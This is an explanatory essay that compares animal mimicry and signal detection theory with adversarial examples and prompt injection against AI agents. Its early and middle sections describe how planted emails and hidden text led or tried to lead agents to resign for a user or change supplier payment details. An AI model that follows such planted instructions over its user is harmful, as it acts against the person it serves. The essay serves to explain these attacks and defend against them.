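# Can any evolved or trained perceptual system escape exploitation by adversaries?

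## What it means to exploit a perceptual system

Perceptual exploitation occurs when one party profits by sending another a misleading signal. Biologists have studied it in mimics and parasites since the nineteenth century. Much later, computer scientists found that a spammer could get past a learned spam filter with a few well-chosen changes to an email. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) dates the first such work to 2004. The same problem now affects AI agents, programs that read messages and web pages and act on a user's behalf.

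A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a reed warbler, a small marsh bird. Parasitic birds lay in three to ten seconds, while birds that raise their own young take at least 20 minutes, according to *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*. The warbler incubates the cuckoo's egg along with its own unless it recognises the egg as foreign and rejects it. While still blind and naked, the cuckoo chick heaves the other eggs and chicks out of the nest, a behaviour studied experimentally in *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks* (Anderson, Moskát and colleagues, 2009). The warblers then feed the cuckoo and raise none of their own brood.

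The AI case comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes a demonstration on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instruction as authoritative, and resigned on the user's behalf. Criminals are trying the same thing. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on an invoice email with hidden text instructing the recipient's AI assistant to add a fake urgent task, changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda, the security company that described the email, did not say how widespread the campaign was, so the report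 is better evidence of attempts than of successes.

The warbler and the agent are both *receivers*, meaning systems that take in a signal and act on it. The cuckoo and the attacker are *senders*. The *mimic* copies the *original*, which is the warbler's own egg in the first case and an instruction from the agent's user in the second. Biologists call the original the "model", but here that word refers only to AI models. *Exploitation* occurs when a sender gains by drawing a response that leaves the receiver worse off than if it had not responded that way. Because the agent has no offspring or money of its own to lose, the definition is extended to count its user's losses as its own.

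A sender can exploit a perceptual system without intending to. Philosophers traditionally held that deceiving someone means causing a false belief on purpose. Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that this definition rules out deception by fireflies and butterflies. Many researchers instead ask whether the sender benefits. Like intention in the older account, the benefit explains why the misleading signal persists and why the receiver's mistake is not an accident.

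The receiver's loss is harder to define because it depends on what we compare the outcome with. The philosopher Brian Skyrms compares what the receiver got with what it would have got had it known the truth. Fallis and Lewis recast one of his games as courtship. Females come in three equally common types, terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic, and the male chooses where to mate. Terrestrial and amphibious females give the same signal, and the male's best reply to it is the beach, which is worth 8 to him. By Skyrms's test, an amphibious female deceives him, because he would have chosen the water had he known her type. The water is worth 10 to him and only 2 to her, while the beach is worth 10 to her.

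Fallis and Lewis reply that this test counts many non-deceptive signals as deceptive, and Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that it does the same to some perfectly cooperative signalling. The game's payoffs show why one might resist the test. A male who ignored every signal would do best by always choosing the water, for an average payoff of 6.7 per encounter. A male who heeds the signals averages 8.7, even though he loses a little to each amphibious female. Whether an encounter harms the receiver is a separate question from whether his habit of responding does. "Exploitation" here describes the encounter, so the amphibious female does exploit the male slightly, even though the habit she exploits benefits him overall.

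### Errors, honest mimics and hiding

Many perceptual errors occur without a sender causing them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and nobody benefits from the error. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) repeats one explanation, that people who live among right-angled buildings learn to expect cubes. Such illusions still expose weaknesses that a sender could exploit, and these weaknesses vary between species. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (Rubin and Kawahara, 2023) notes that people, dolphins and goldfish misjudge the size of a circle surrounded by larger or smaller circles. Baboons do not, and dogs, chickens and pigeons err in the opposite direction from adult humans.

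Mimicry can also leave the receiver no worse off. Many stinging wasps share the same yellow and black stripes, a resemblance that *A hypothesis to explain accuracy of wasp resemblances* describes as mutually beneficial. Biologists call this Müllerian mimicry. A bird that has learned the pattern from one species avoids the others and suffers fewer stings. *Visual-, Olfactory-, and Nectar-Taste-Based Flower Aposematism* makes the general point that a shared warning reduces the damage to both the defended species and its enemies. In Batesian mimicry, by contrast, harmless insects have the same stripes, and a bird that avoids them is worse off, though only by a missed meal.

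Concealment works by preventing detection. A bird that never notices a moth against tree bark has nothing to misread. Rubin and Kawahara separate camouflage from the traits they classify because camouflage stops a predator from perceiving an object at all, while those traits work after detection. Caterpillars that look like twigs, for example, can mislead a predator that has already detected them. When experimenters placed these caterpillars on a blank background, chicks that already knew twigs approached them more slowly and handled them more cautiously than chicks that did not. Malicious emails combine concealment with signaling. The attacker uses invisible text or zero-width characters to hide an instruction from the human reader, and the same words serve as a signal to the assistant.

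### Close copies and perceptual shortcuts

Some deceptive traits faithfully reproduce the appearance of something else. At least 52 species of bird lead predators away from their nests by trailing a wing as though it were broken. According to Rubin and Kawahara, this display contains all the visual information of a real injury. A predator gains little by looking more closely, because there are few visible signs that the injury is fake.

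Other traits are imprecise imitations that succeed because the receiver relies on shortcuts. Many hoverflies, for example, look only roughly like wasps. In an experiment with artificial prey, blue tits relied heavily on colour and less on pattern and shape, so a mimic with the right colour can be less accurate in other respects. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* observes that resemblance need only be good enough to fool the receiver. These shortcuts are reasonable because speed, accuracy and efficiency trade off against one another, and *Deceptive pollinator lures benefit from physical and perceptual proximity to flowers* traces the biases that predators exploit to these trade-offs. Rubin and Kawahara suggest that such imitations are more specific to a particular receiver than faithful copies are. For instance, false heads on butterfly wings draw the attacks of jumping spiders but do not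 seem to influence praying mantises.

What a defence can achieve depends on whether the attack exploits a shortcut or copies a genuine signal. A receiver can in principle stop using a shortcut, though this takes more time or effort. Against a perfect copy, it has to find another source of information or accept some fakes. An instruction planted in an email is close to a perfect copy, because the attacker can write exactly what the user might have typed, and then only its origin distinguishes it from the user's own instructions.

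Fooling images look more like exploited shortcuts to people, but they may be very good imitations to the network. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change invisible to people. He also describes "rubbish" images and patterns, which are meaningless to people but still get confident labels. Spectacle frames printed with one such pattern made face-recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. A person sees neither a gibbon nor the actress in these cases, but *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish* warns biologists against judging likeness by their own eyes, since the receiver's perception is what shapes a mimic.

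### The vocabulary of attacks on machines

The altered panda is an *adversarial example*: an input changed slightly, by some stated measure of distance, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such changes as small but deliberately worst-case, which distinguishes them from random noise. The *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the adversary may make. A typical budget might allow each pixel to change by at most 8 of its 256 brightness levels. Robustness under one measure of distance is little evidence of robustness under another, so a claim that a classifier is "robust" is incomplete unless it includes both the measure and the budget.

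*Robust risk* is the probability that some change within the budget pushes a randomly drawn input into an error. For a classifier f, an input x and a distance d, it is

P[ there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε for which f(x′) is wrong ].

When the budget ε is zero, robust risk equals the ordinary error rate, and it can only stay level or rise as the budget grows. Suppose a classifier gets 5 of 100 unaltered photographs wrong, and for each of another 40, some change within the budget would make it fail. Its error rate is 5% and its robust risk is 45%. Robust risk counts a photograph as an error if any version within the budget would fool the classifier, however hard that version is to find, and it gives trivial and disastrous errors the same weight.

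*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network. Earlier that year, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) had shown how to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors by using the gradient to find the direction of change that most quickly lowers a detector's maliciousness score.

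*Prompt injection* means placing text or images where an AI agent will read them, so that the agent follows the adversary's instructions instead of its user's. The attacker can write anything, without staying close to a starting text, so a perturbation budget has no obvious counterpart here. Results about robust risk therefore do not carry over to agents without further argument.

### Four things "no system can escape" might mean

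Someone who says that no perceptual system can escape exploitation may be making any of these claims:

1. Fooling inputs exist.
2. An adversary can afford to find them.
3. Exploitation persists after the receiver adapts.
4. The losses outweigh what the receiver gains by perceiving and responding at all.

People often offer evidence for one of these as though it settled another further down. It need not.

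Inputs that fool a perceptual system can exist even if no realistic adversary could find them. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed a way to attack the brain activity of primates directly. They found that neurons in the visual system were about as susceptible to small image changes as artificial networks trained to resist them. Fooling inputs therefore exist, at least for neurons, but the search for them relied on brain activity that no predator or forger can access. There may be an easier way to find such inputs, but this experiment does not provide one.

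An attack that works on a perceptual system may later stop working. OpenAI's automated attacker, itself a language model, developed attacks by simulating the agent's reaction to a draft and revising the draft in response. It could also see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it had found, and Dataconomy (2025) reported that the updated agent spotted one of them, a prompt injection, while scanning the inbox and flagged it to the user. OpenAI expects adversaries to keep adapting and thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", so agents in general may well remain exploitable even though this attack stopped working. *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication* notes that pollinators can similarly learn to avoid flowers that offer no reward, which may limit how common deceptive plants become.

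Exploitation can also persist without ruining the receiver. At Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire, cuckoos parasitised 24% of reed warbler nests in 1985, although the warblers mobbed adult cuckoos and rejected some foreign eggs. By 2012 the cuckoos had declined and parasitised only 1% of nests. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo*, found no change in warbler abundance over that period. If cuckoos had been severely limiting the warbler population, we would expect it to have grown as they declined, though a shortage of reed beds could also have held it level. A pair that raises a cuckoo loses its whole brood, but about three in four nests held no cuckoo even in 1985, and a warbler that refused to incubate any egg would raise no young.

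The list is not strictly ordered, because a large enough loss can be ruinous the first time, before the receiver has had a chance to adapt. A deceived agent can lose whatever its user has given it access to, such as a bank account or a company's files, whereas a deceived warbler loses one brood.

That possibility is the main argument for *containment*, which means limiting what a receiver can do or lose when a deception succeeds, rather than preventing the deception. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need for the task, and to check carefully when it asks for confirmation before making a purchase or sending an email. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details. Logging out does not make an agent better at recognising a planted instruction, but it limits which accounts the instruction can affect.

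Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that OpenAI's admission raised the question of whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. The existence of inputs that fool a perceptual system is not enough to show that robust perception is a lost cause and that containment has to take its place. Whether containment should replace the effort to make perception robust or work alongside it will depend on evidence about how hard these inputs are to find, whether they still work after the receiver adapts, and how much they harm the receiver.

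## Why the best possible receiver still accepts some fakes

A reed warbler could avoid ever raising a cuckoo by throwing out every egg that looked slightly odd. But its own eggs vary, so it would throw out many of those too. Signal detection theory, which was developed in psychology to explain how people tell a signal from background noise, can be used to find the best compromise between accepting fakes and rejecting the real thing. Lynn (2005) applies it to mimicry by treating each prey item a predator meets as having some probability of being the original and some of being a mimic. The best compromise usually lets some fakes through, so a receiver that is sometimes fooled is not necessarily badly designed.

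### Two errors and one threshold

Suppose a receiver combines everything it perceives about a signal into one number, x, that measures how far the signal is from the one it expects. For an egg, x might combine differences in colour, spotting and size. The values of x for genuine signals form a bell curve centred on 0, and those for fakes form one centred on d. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, they are the distributions N(0,1) and N(d,1). The curves overlap, so a value of x in the overlap could come from a genuine signal or a fake.

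The receiver sets an *acceptance threshold*, t, and rejects any signal with x above it. It can then make a *false rejection*, treating a genuine signal as a fake, or a *false acceptance*, treating a fake as genuine. Lowering t reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both requires the curves to move apart or become narrower, which increases d, the measure of how well the receiver can tell the signals apart.

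To find the best threshold, suppose that a share p of signals are fakes, that a false rejection costs R and a false acceptance costs A, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Write g(x) and f(x) for the heights of the genuine and fake curves at x. Accepting a signal risks the cost A and rejecting it risks the cost R, so the receiver should reject when

p A f(x) > (1 − p) R g(x).

For these curves, f(x)/g(x) equals exp(dx − d²/2), which rises with x. Taking logarithms and solving for x, the receiver should reject whenever x is greater than

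t = d/2 + (1/d) ln[(1 − p)R / (pA)].

The curves cross at d/2. The other term raises the threshold when fakes are rare or false rejections do a lot of harm, and lowers it when fakes are common or false acceptances do a lot of harm. Equivalently, the receiver should reject a signal once the probability that it is fake exceeds R/(R + A).

Take an example in which one signal in ten is a fake (p = 0.1) and a false acceptance costs three times as much as a false rejection (R = 1, A = 3). The receiver should then reject anything more than 25% likely to be a fake. How well it does depends on d:

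| Separation d | Best threshold t | Fakes accepted | Genuine signals rejected | Average cost per signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 73% | 5.5% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 33% | 6.1% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 13% | 3.1% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 4% | 1.1% | 0.02 |

A receiver that accepted everything would lose an average of 0.30 per signal. At d = 2, the best receiver halves that loss while still accepting a third of the fakes. To accept only 1% of them, it would have to reject 63% of genuine signals, and its average loss would rise to 0.57, which is worse than accepting everything.

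The best threshold also depends heavily on the stakes and on how common fakes are. If the penalty for a false acceptance is 100 instead of 3, the best receiver at d = 2 accepts only 1.4% of fakes, but it rejects 58% of genuine signals. If the penalty stays at 3 but fakes make up one in a hundred signals instead of one in ten, it accepts 77% of them. Each fake is therefore more likely to be accepted when fakes are rare, but the receiver accepts fewer in total because it meets so few.

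### What rejection costs a reed warbler

Biologists have measured some of these losses in the field. In *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism determine whether reed warblers should accept*, Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996) used signal detection theory to ask when a warbler should try to get rid of a cuckoo egg that closely resembles its own. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) explains the calculation, which draws on experiments with artificial eggs in wild nests.

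A warbler's nest normally holds four of its own eggs, but a parasitised nest holds three and a cuckoo egg, because the cuckoo removes one when she lays. A warbler that accepts every egg keeps all four in a normal nest and loses all its eggs in a parasitised one. If a warbler with a parasitised nest tries to reject the odd egg, it picks the wrong one 30% of the time, which leaves the cuckoo in the nest, and it loses its whole brood. The other 70% of the time, it removes the cuckoo egg but cracks an average of half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5. It therefore keeps an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs.

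Trying to reject an egg is also risky when the nest has no cuckoo egg. Davies and his colleagues assumed that the warbler would again err 30% of the time, throwing out 1.2 of its own eggs per mistake. That leaves an average of 3.64 eggs, which Davies rounds to 3.6.

| | Nest parasitised | Nest not parasitised |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 eggs | 4 eggs |
| Try to reject | 1.75 eggs | 3.6 eggs |

Rejection gains 1.75 eggs in a parasitised nest and loses 0.4 in an unparasitised one. It is worthwhile when the chance of parasitism is above 19%, or 17% using unrounded figures. In the 1996 paper, this threshold ranges from 19% to 41%.

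Real parasitism rates were mostly lower. Davies reports rates of 22% in 1985 and 9% in 1986 on the fenland study sites, and the average for Britain was 6%. The warblers accordingly accepted 97% of artificial eggs that resembled their own and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. When the experimenters put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of the lookalike eggs rose to 56%. Cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it; if every visit meant a cuckoo egg, the warblers should have rejected every time. Davies concluded that the theory would be hard to test quantitatively until biologists knew how warblers judge the risk.

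The least reliable number in the calculation is the assumed 30% error rate in unparasitised nests. On Davies's other figures, if the true rate were below about 14%, rejection would have been the better policy even at the 9% parasitism of 1986. The case for accepting is much stronger where cuckoos are very rare. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* (Lindholm 1999) calculates the error rate at which accepting and rejecting do equally well. With 1% parasitism, a warbler should accept if it would otherwise throw out one of its own eggs in more than about one in 190 unparasitised nests.

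### Thresholds that move with the risk

If the best threshold depends on how common fakes are, a receiver should become stricter when fakes become more common. The biologist H. K. Reeve proposed this in 1989 as the optimal acceptance threshold hypothesis, in work on how animals recognise members of their own species. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) reviews its application to egg rejection.

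The reed warblers of Wicken Fen fit the idea well. As cuckoos declined there between 1985 and 1997, the warblers' rejection of eggs that looked unlike their own fell from 75% of nests to 25%. Davies thinks this was too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting. They have good reason to accept more eggs when cuckoos are rare. Most reed warblers breed in only one or two summers, Davies told the University of Cambridge, so a pair that mistakes its own egg for a cuckoo's loses a great deal. Across four British sites, Lindholm also found that warblers facing less parasitism tolerated more artificial eggs. Young warblers settle almost 50 km from their birthplace on average, which makes lasting genetic differences between the sites unlikely.

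Experiments on single nests show how quickly the threshold can move. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the grey bushchat, a small Chinese songbird that cuckoos parasitise. Only 1 of 18 bushchats rejected a blue artificial egg, but 6 of 11 rejected it when they had just thrown out a conspicuous white egg. However, this second group met the blue egg later in incubation, so they had also had more time to learn what their own eggs looked like.

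An experiment on American robins avoids that problem. In *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (2023), Xu, Servedio and colleagues gave every nest two artificial eggs, one after the other. The first resembled either a robin's own egg or the egg of a cowbird, the robin's local brood parasite. The second was always deep blue. Robins rejected the blue egg in 18 of the 23 nests that first received a cowbird-like egg and in 9 of the 20 that first received a robin-like one.

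Some hosts do not adjust their egg rejection to the risk of parasitism, and some signs of danger have no effect. Lindholm showed stuffed cuckoos to warblers at two sites where parasitism was absent or very rare, and at one of them also played cuckoo calls for hours a day. Rejection did not increase. Ye and Yang (2026), in *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, found no seasonal change in rejection by the tits, which reject more than 90% of foreign eggs during incubation. The tits accepted every foreign egg during laying, when they cover their clutch with nest material and cannot see it. Ye and Yang suggest that the covering protects the eggs from predators, in which case the tits give up a defence against parasitism for one against predators.

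### Recognising a fake and accepting it anyway

A receiver may accept a fake because it can't distinguish it from the real thing, which is a problem with d. It may also accept a fake despite some evidence that it is fake, because rejecting it would be too risky. That is a problem with t.

Lindholm saw warblers doing the latter. After adding hard resin eggs to nests, she watched some birds peck them up to 100 times in half an hour. A bird that attacks only one egg has evidently told it apart from the rest. Birds that pecked an egg at Wicken Fen went on to reject it, but those at the two sites with little or no parasitism were as likely to keep it as to reject it. The resin eggs were hard to break, which may explain why some birds gave up, but the Wicken birds managed to reject the same eggs. When Lindholm instead painted one of the warblers' own, breakable eggs brown, birds at an unparasitised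 site rejected it more often than they had rejected the resin eggs. Many of them could apparently recognise an odd egg but would not put much effort into removing it. *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host* also distinguishes recognising an egg from ejecting it, as its title indicates.

The two kinds of acceptance call for different remedies. A receiver held back by the cost of rejecting can improve as soon as rejection becomes cheaper or fakes become more common. One that cannot tell needs better information, and making it stricter would only cost it genuine signals. An experimenter can separate the cases by raising the apparent risk while leaving the fakes unchanged. If the receiver then rejects more fakes without rejecting genuine signals at the same rate, it could tell them apart to some extent all along. (Some hosts accept glaringly different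 eggs, perhaps because rejection has not yet had time to evolve.)

### Wiley's argument and its dependence on overlap

The biologist R. Haven Wiley has used signal detection theory to argue that deception is a permanent feature of communication. *Communication in noise is the window on cognition* starts from the premise that noise is inevitable, so receivers make errors. Honest senders can reduce those errors by exaggerating their signals, but exaggeration also has disadvantages, so they do best to stop before the signal is unmistakable. Brumm (2013), in *Animal Communication and Noise*, summarises the result as a balance in which both signals and the performance of receivers are "optimal but not ideal". Deceivers can exploit the remaining errors, and a receiver that tried to eliminate them would lose more than it gained. Wiley therefore argues in *Do Mine Ears Deceive Me?* that honesty and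 deception can both be stable.

Because even the best possible receiver accepts some fakes, persistent deception doesn't prove that a receiver is defective. This result gives much weaker support to the idea that receivers are bound to be exploited. An optimal receiver does at least as well by responding to signals as by ignoring them all, since it could always ignore them. How many fakes it accepts also depends on how much they overlap with genuine signals. In the worked example, the share accepted falls from 73% to 4% as d rises from 1 to 4. It never reaches zero because the example uses bell curves, whose tails never end. If there were a gap between the genuine signals and the fakes, a threshold in the gap would make no errors.

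A new cue can reduce the overlap. Suppose the receiver at d = 2 finds a second cue that separates genuine signals from fakes equally well, with noise independent of the first. Together the cues give a separation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. With the best threshold, false acceptances fall from 33% to 15% and false rejections from 6.1% to 3.6%. The receiver must still trade one kind of error against the other, but it makes fewer of both. For an AI agent reading email, reliable information about who wrote each instruction could be such a cue. Brumm notes that animals, too, can gain from combining senses when the noise in each is different, though he considers the evidence so far sparse.

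American robins face little overlap between their own eggs and the fakes. Cowbird eggs are beige and speckled while robin eggs are plain blue-green, and robins reject cowbird eggs in up to 100% of trials. Croston and Hauber (2015), in *Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection*, painted robins' own eggs to make clutches more or less uniform, then added a blue artificial egg. The change in variation did not affect whether robins rejected the artificial egg. Croston and Hauber expected this result because more variation among its own eggs should hamper a host that has to spot a close copy, and cowbirds do not mimic robin eggs.

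A more surprising case comes from Zambia, where a parasite, the cuckoo finch, does mimic its hosts' eggs. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped one egg in each nest for an egg from another female of the same species. Of the four host species they compared, the zitting cisticola was the least likely both to accept a foreign egg and to reject its own. It accepted 40% of the foreign eggs, against about half for the others, and rejected one of its own in only one of 90 trials. By chance, the experimenters had given it too many eggs that matched its own. After correcting for this, they estimated that it would accept about 15%, against more than 35% for each of the others.

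Zitting cisticola eggs come in six distinct types, and each female lays only one. She can accept anything of her own type and reject the rest. Dixit and colleagues present the result as a challenge to the idea of a strict trade-off between errors, but the trade-off still holds for any one pair of curves. The species differ in the shape of their curves, and the cisticola has better ones. Even she will accept a foreign egg of her own type, which would be one foreign egg in six if all the types were equally common. The comparison covers only four species, so some other peculiarity of the cisticola could also be responsible.

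Another limitation is that the theory, as used so far, takes the fakes' curve as given. A cuckoo cannot redesign her egg after studying a particular warbler's threshold, but a human attacker who can make repeated attempts may be able to adjust fakes to a receiver's threshold. In the worked example at d = 2, an attacker who could choose x freely would put every fake just below 1.55, and the receiver would accept them all. The 33% figure applies only to fakes made without knowledge of the threshold.

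### When the mimic adapts as well

Mimics can also evolve, and hosts that get better at spotting them select for better mimicry. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that great reed warblers learn to discriminate more finely as they get older. Xu and colleagues simulated the joint evolution of cowbirds and a single host species to test whether such learning might relieve the pressure on hosts to evolve sharper inherited discrimination.

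In the simulation, each host lays two clutches in her life. She compares the two largest eggs in the nest, and is more likely to throw out the largest when the difference between them is greater. "Size" can stand for any visible feature of an egg. If she throws one out, she becomes stricter with her next clutch, whether or not the egg was a cowbird's. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of this learning and ran each simulation for at least 1,000 generations.

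Contrary to the simple expectation, stronger learning led hosts to evolve narrower inherited thresholds. It also led cowbirds to evolve eggs more like the host's, at least when there were two female cowbirds for every 100 female hosts, enough to parasitise a fifth of nests. So t and d both fell. A stricter host does not necessarily accept fewer fakes than its ancestors did, because the closer mimicry offsets some of the benefit of being stricter.

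With very strong learning, or with more cowbirds, the mimicry became worse again. Cowbird eggs kept shrinking after they had matched the host's eggs in size, and under very strong learning the hosts eventually became less strict because they were throwing out too many of their own eggs. The cowbird eggs overshot partly because the simulated hosts only ever discard the largest egg, so an unusually small egg is safe. Xu and colleagues expect that real hosts would evolve a different rule. Their simulation also gives each species an egg size at which its embryos survive best, so a cowbird that copies its host more closely lays less viable eggs.

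## Species that stay exploited

Many orchids attract insects without offering nectar. Schiestl (2005) recounts that Charles Darwin confirmed the nectar was missing but found it "utterly incredible" that bees would keep visiting such flowers. Natural selection should favour insects that stay away, just as it favoured stricter hosts in the cowbird simulation. Yet some receivers keep responding to their exploiters, even when a mistake wastes their sperm or kills them. Biologists have proposed several explanations, which differ on whether the receiver could do better.

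### Orchids that imitate female wasps

Several hundred species of orchid attract male insects by imitating females. The male tries to mate with the flower and carries off its pollen. In the Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis*, the long-range lure is a single chemical that females of its pollinator, the wasp *Neozeleboria cryptoides*, also produce (Schiestl, Peakall and colleagues, *The Chemistry of Sexual Deception in an Orchid-Wasp Pollination System*). Males in the field could not tell the orchid's scent from a female's (Wong and Schiestl, *How an orchid harms its pollinator*).

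The flowers are not exact copies of females. Schiestl (2004), in *Floral evolution and pollinator mate choice in a sexually deceptive orchid*, found that they gave off on average ten times as much of the pheromone as females, and that the part resembling a female's body was longer and broader than a real female's. Males offered two dummies of the same size preferred the one with more pheromone. In principle, a male could avoid orchids by ignoring unusually strong scents. But scent weakens with distance, so a strong scent may also mean that a real female is close, and a male that hesitates may lose her to a rival.

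The males do learn to avoid places. Wong and Schiestl found that they stayed away from areas containing orchids. This harmed the females there, which drew fewer males than females on their own, and none of those males tried to mate. The avoidance doesn't last. Whitehead and Peakall, in *Short-term but not long-term patch avoidance in an orchid-pollinating solitary wasp*, put out synthetic pheromone and marked the wasps that came. Visits fell sharply after the first minute and stayed low for the rest of the trial, which lasted up to an hour. Over periods longer than a day, however, wasps caught at one spot were more likely than others to turn up there again.

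Females may be able to limit the damage. Wong, Salzmann and Schiestl (2004), in *Pollinator attractiveness increases with distance from flowering orchids*, found that a female's scent attracts males more effectively farther from the orchids. Females have no wings, but one that walked away from a patch before signalling might do better.

Tongue orchids (*Cryptostylis*) take more from their pollinator. *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation* (Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein, 2008) reported that males of the orchid dupe wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*, frequently ejaculate on the flower. *Orchid sexual deceit affects pollinator sperm transfer* (Brunton Martin, O'Hanlon and Gaskett) compared wasps from places with and without the orchids to measure the loss. *Sexually deceptive orchids elicit sperm wastage* (Brunton Martin, 2020) describes the method. Brunton Martin lured males to an orchid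 in a mesh tent, let some mate with it and stopped the others. She then dissected the wasps and counted the sperm left in them and on the flowers.

The average male stored about 50,000 sperm and released about 10% of them in one encounter. Males that had mated with a flower had significantly less sperm than those that had not, so they may run short, at least temporarily. Not every visit uses this much sperm. *Lissopimpla excelsa* also pollinates a related orchid, *Cryptostylis ovata*, and *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?* cites fieldwork in which only 33% of the wasps that landed on a first visit tried to copulate.

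Males from places with orchids left less sperm on the flowers than males from places without orchids. They may have grown wary of orchids. Or they may have mistaken the orchids for females and rationed their sperm because females seemed abundant, in which case the orchids were still deceiving them. The results are consistent with both explanations.

The wasps' way of reproducing reduces the effect on their population, though it doesn't help males recognise the flowers. Fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so a female that gets no sperm can still have sons. Gaskett and colleagues suggest that this may even help the orchids, since the sons can pollinate them.

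### Lures that kill, and a false ant grub

A bolas spider lures male moths with scent and catches them with a ball of glue on a silk thread. *Chemical mimicry*, by Stowe, Tumlinson and Heath, identified three compounds from moth sex pheromones in the scent of hunting females. Rubin and Kawahara report that about 90% of the moths these spiders catch are males of the target species. The spiders also change their blend during the night to catch different species. *Detection of prey by a spider that aggressively mimics pheromone blends*, by Haynes, Yeargan and Gemeno, found that a spider can release the scent before she has made her ball of glue, and that she starts making it when she senses a moth's wingbeats.

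Some fireflies use light in a similar way. Males flash as they search for mates, and females of their own species flash back. Females of *Photuris versicolor* imitate the replies of several other species and eat the males that come. Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014), in *Sexual deception*, note that *Photuris* females already flash to attract their own mates, so imitating other species probably takes little extra effort. The imitation may also be flexible, which would make it harder to escape than a fixed copy of one species' signal.

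Large blue butterflies exploit the care that ants give their young. The caterpillar leaves its food plant while still small and waits for a *Myrmica* ant to carry it to the nest. Chemicals on its skin resemble those of the ants' own grubs, and the workers treat it as a grub. In some species of large blue the caterpillar then eats the grubs, while in others the workers feed it, leaving less food for the grubs. Ants rely on such chemicals to recognise their nestmates, so a colony that became stricter about them would risk rejecting its own young.

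The harm in these cases varies widely. A male wasp loses some time or sperm and an ant colony loses some of its brood, but a moth or firefly loses all its future matings. Severe harm evidently does not guarantee that the receiver will evolve a defence.

### Can predators see the difference?

Some species may stay exploited because their senses are too poor to tell the fake from the original. Hoverflies offer a good test because many look only roughly like wasps, and biologists have long wondered why they still fool predators. Living hoverflies cover only part of the range of possible imitations. To fill in the rest, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, scanned real flies and wasps, blended their size, shape, colour and pattern by computer, and printed the blends in coloured plastic. To a human eye, the closest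 imitation looked much more like a common wasp than any living hoverfly does.

The researchers fixed the prints to the lids of small dishes in a wood near Cambridge. For three weeks, wild great tits could find a mealworm under each fly and nothing under each wasp. The birds had no preference at first, but by the end flies made up 88% of the first 15 dishes they opened at each feeder. The researchers then added the intermediate forms, all with mealworms underneath. After about ten days, the birds were opening the wasp dishes significantly later than those with any other form, including the forms that were 75% wasp.

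Great tits can therefore learn very fine distinctions, and a wild bird that leaves a crude hoverfly alone may well be able to tell it from a wasp. However, the conditions were favourable, because the prints kept still and the birds could compare them side by side. A bird that chose wrongly lost only a little time, whereas a real wasp might sting it. In signal detection terms, the tits' curves were well separated, and their caution in the wild may come from where they set the threshold.

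The birds' selectivity also seemed to depend on their motivation. In a second experiment, most of the prints were blends or exaggerations of two wasp species. The birds, mostly great tits with a few blue tits, became less selective over about ten days but still discriminated to some extent. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the task had become hard enough to reduce the birds' motivation.

Other predators were easier to fool. Praying mantises and crab spiders treated prints that were 50% wasp much like wasps, while jumping spiders did so only at 75%. The comparison is rough because the team used just eight mantises and nine jumping spiders, and trained all the invertebrates with an unpleasant experience instead of an empty dish. Even so, an imitation that a great tit can tell from a wasp may still fool a mantis. Where mantises do much of the hunting, hoverflies would face little selection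 pressure to look more like wasps.

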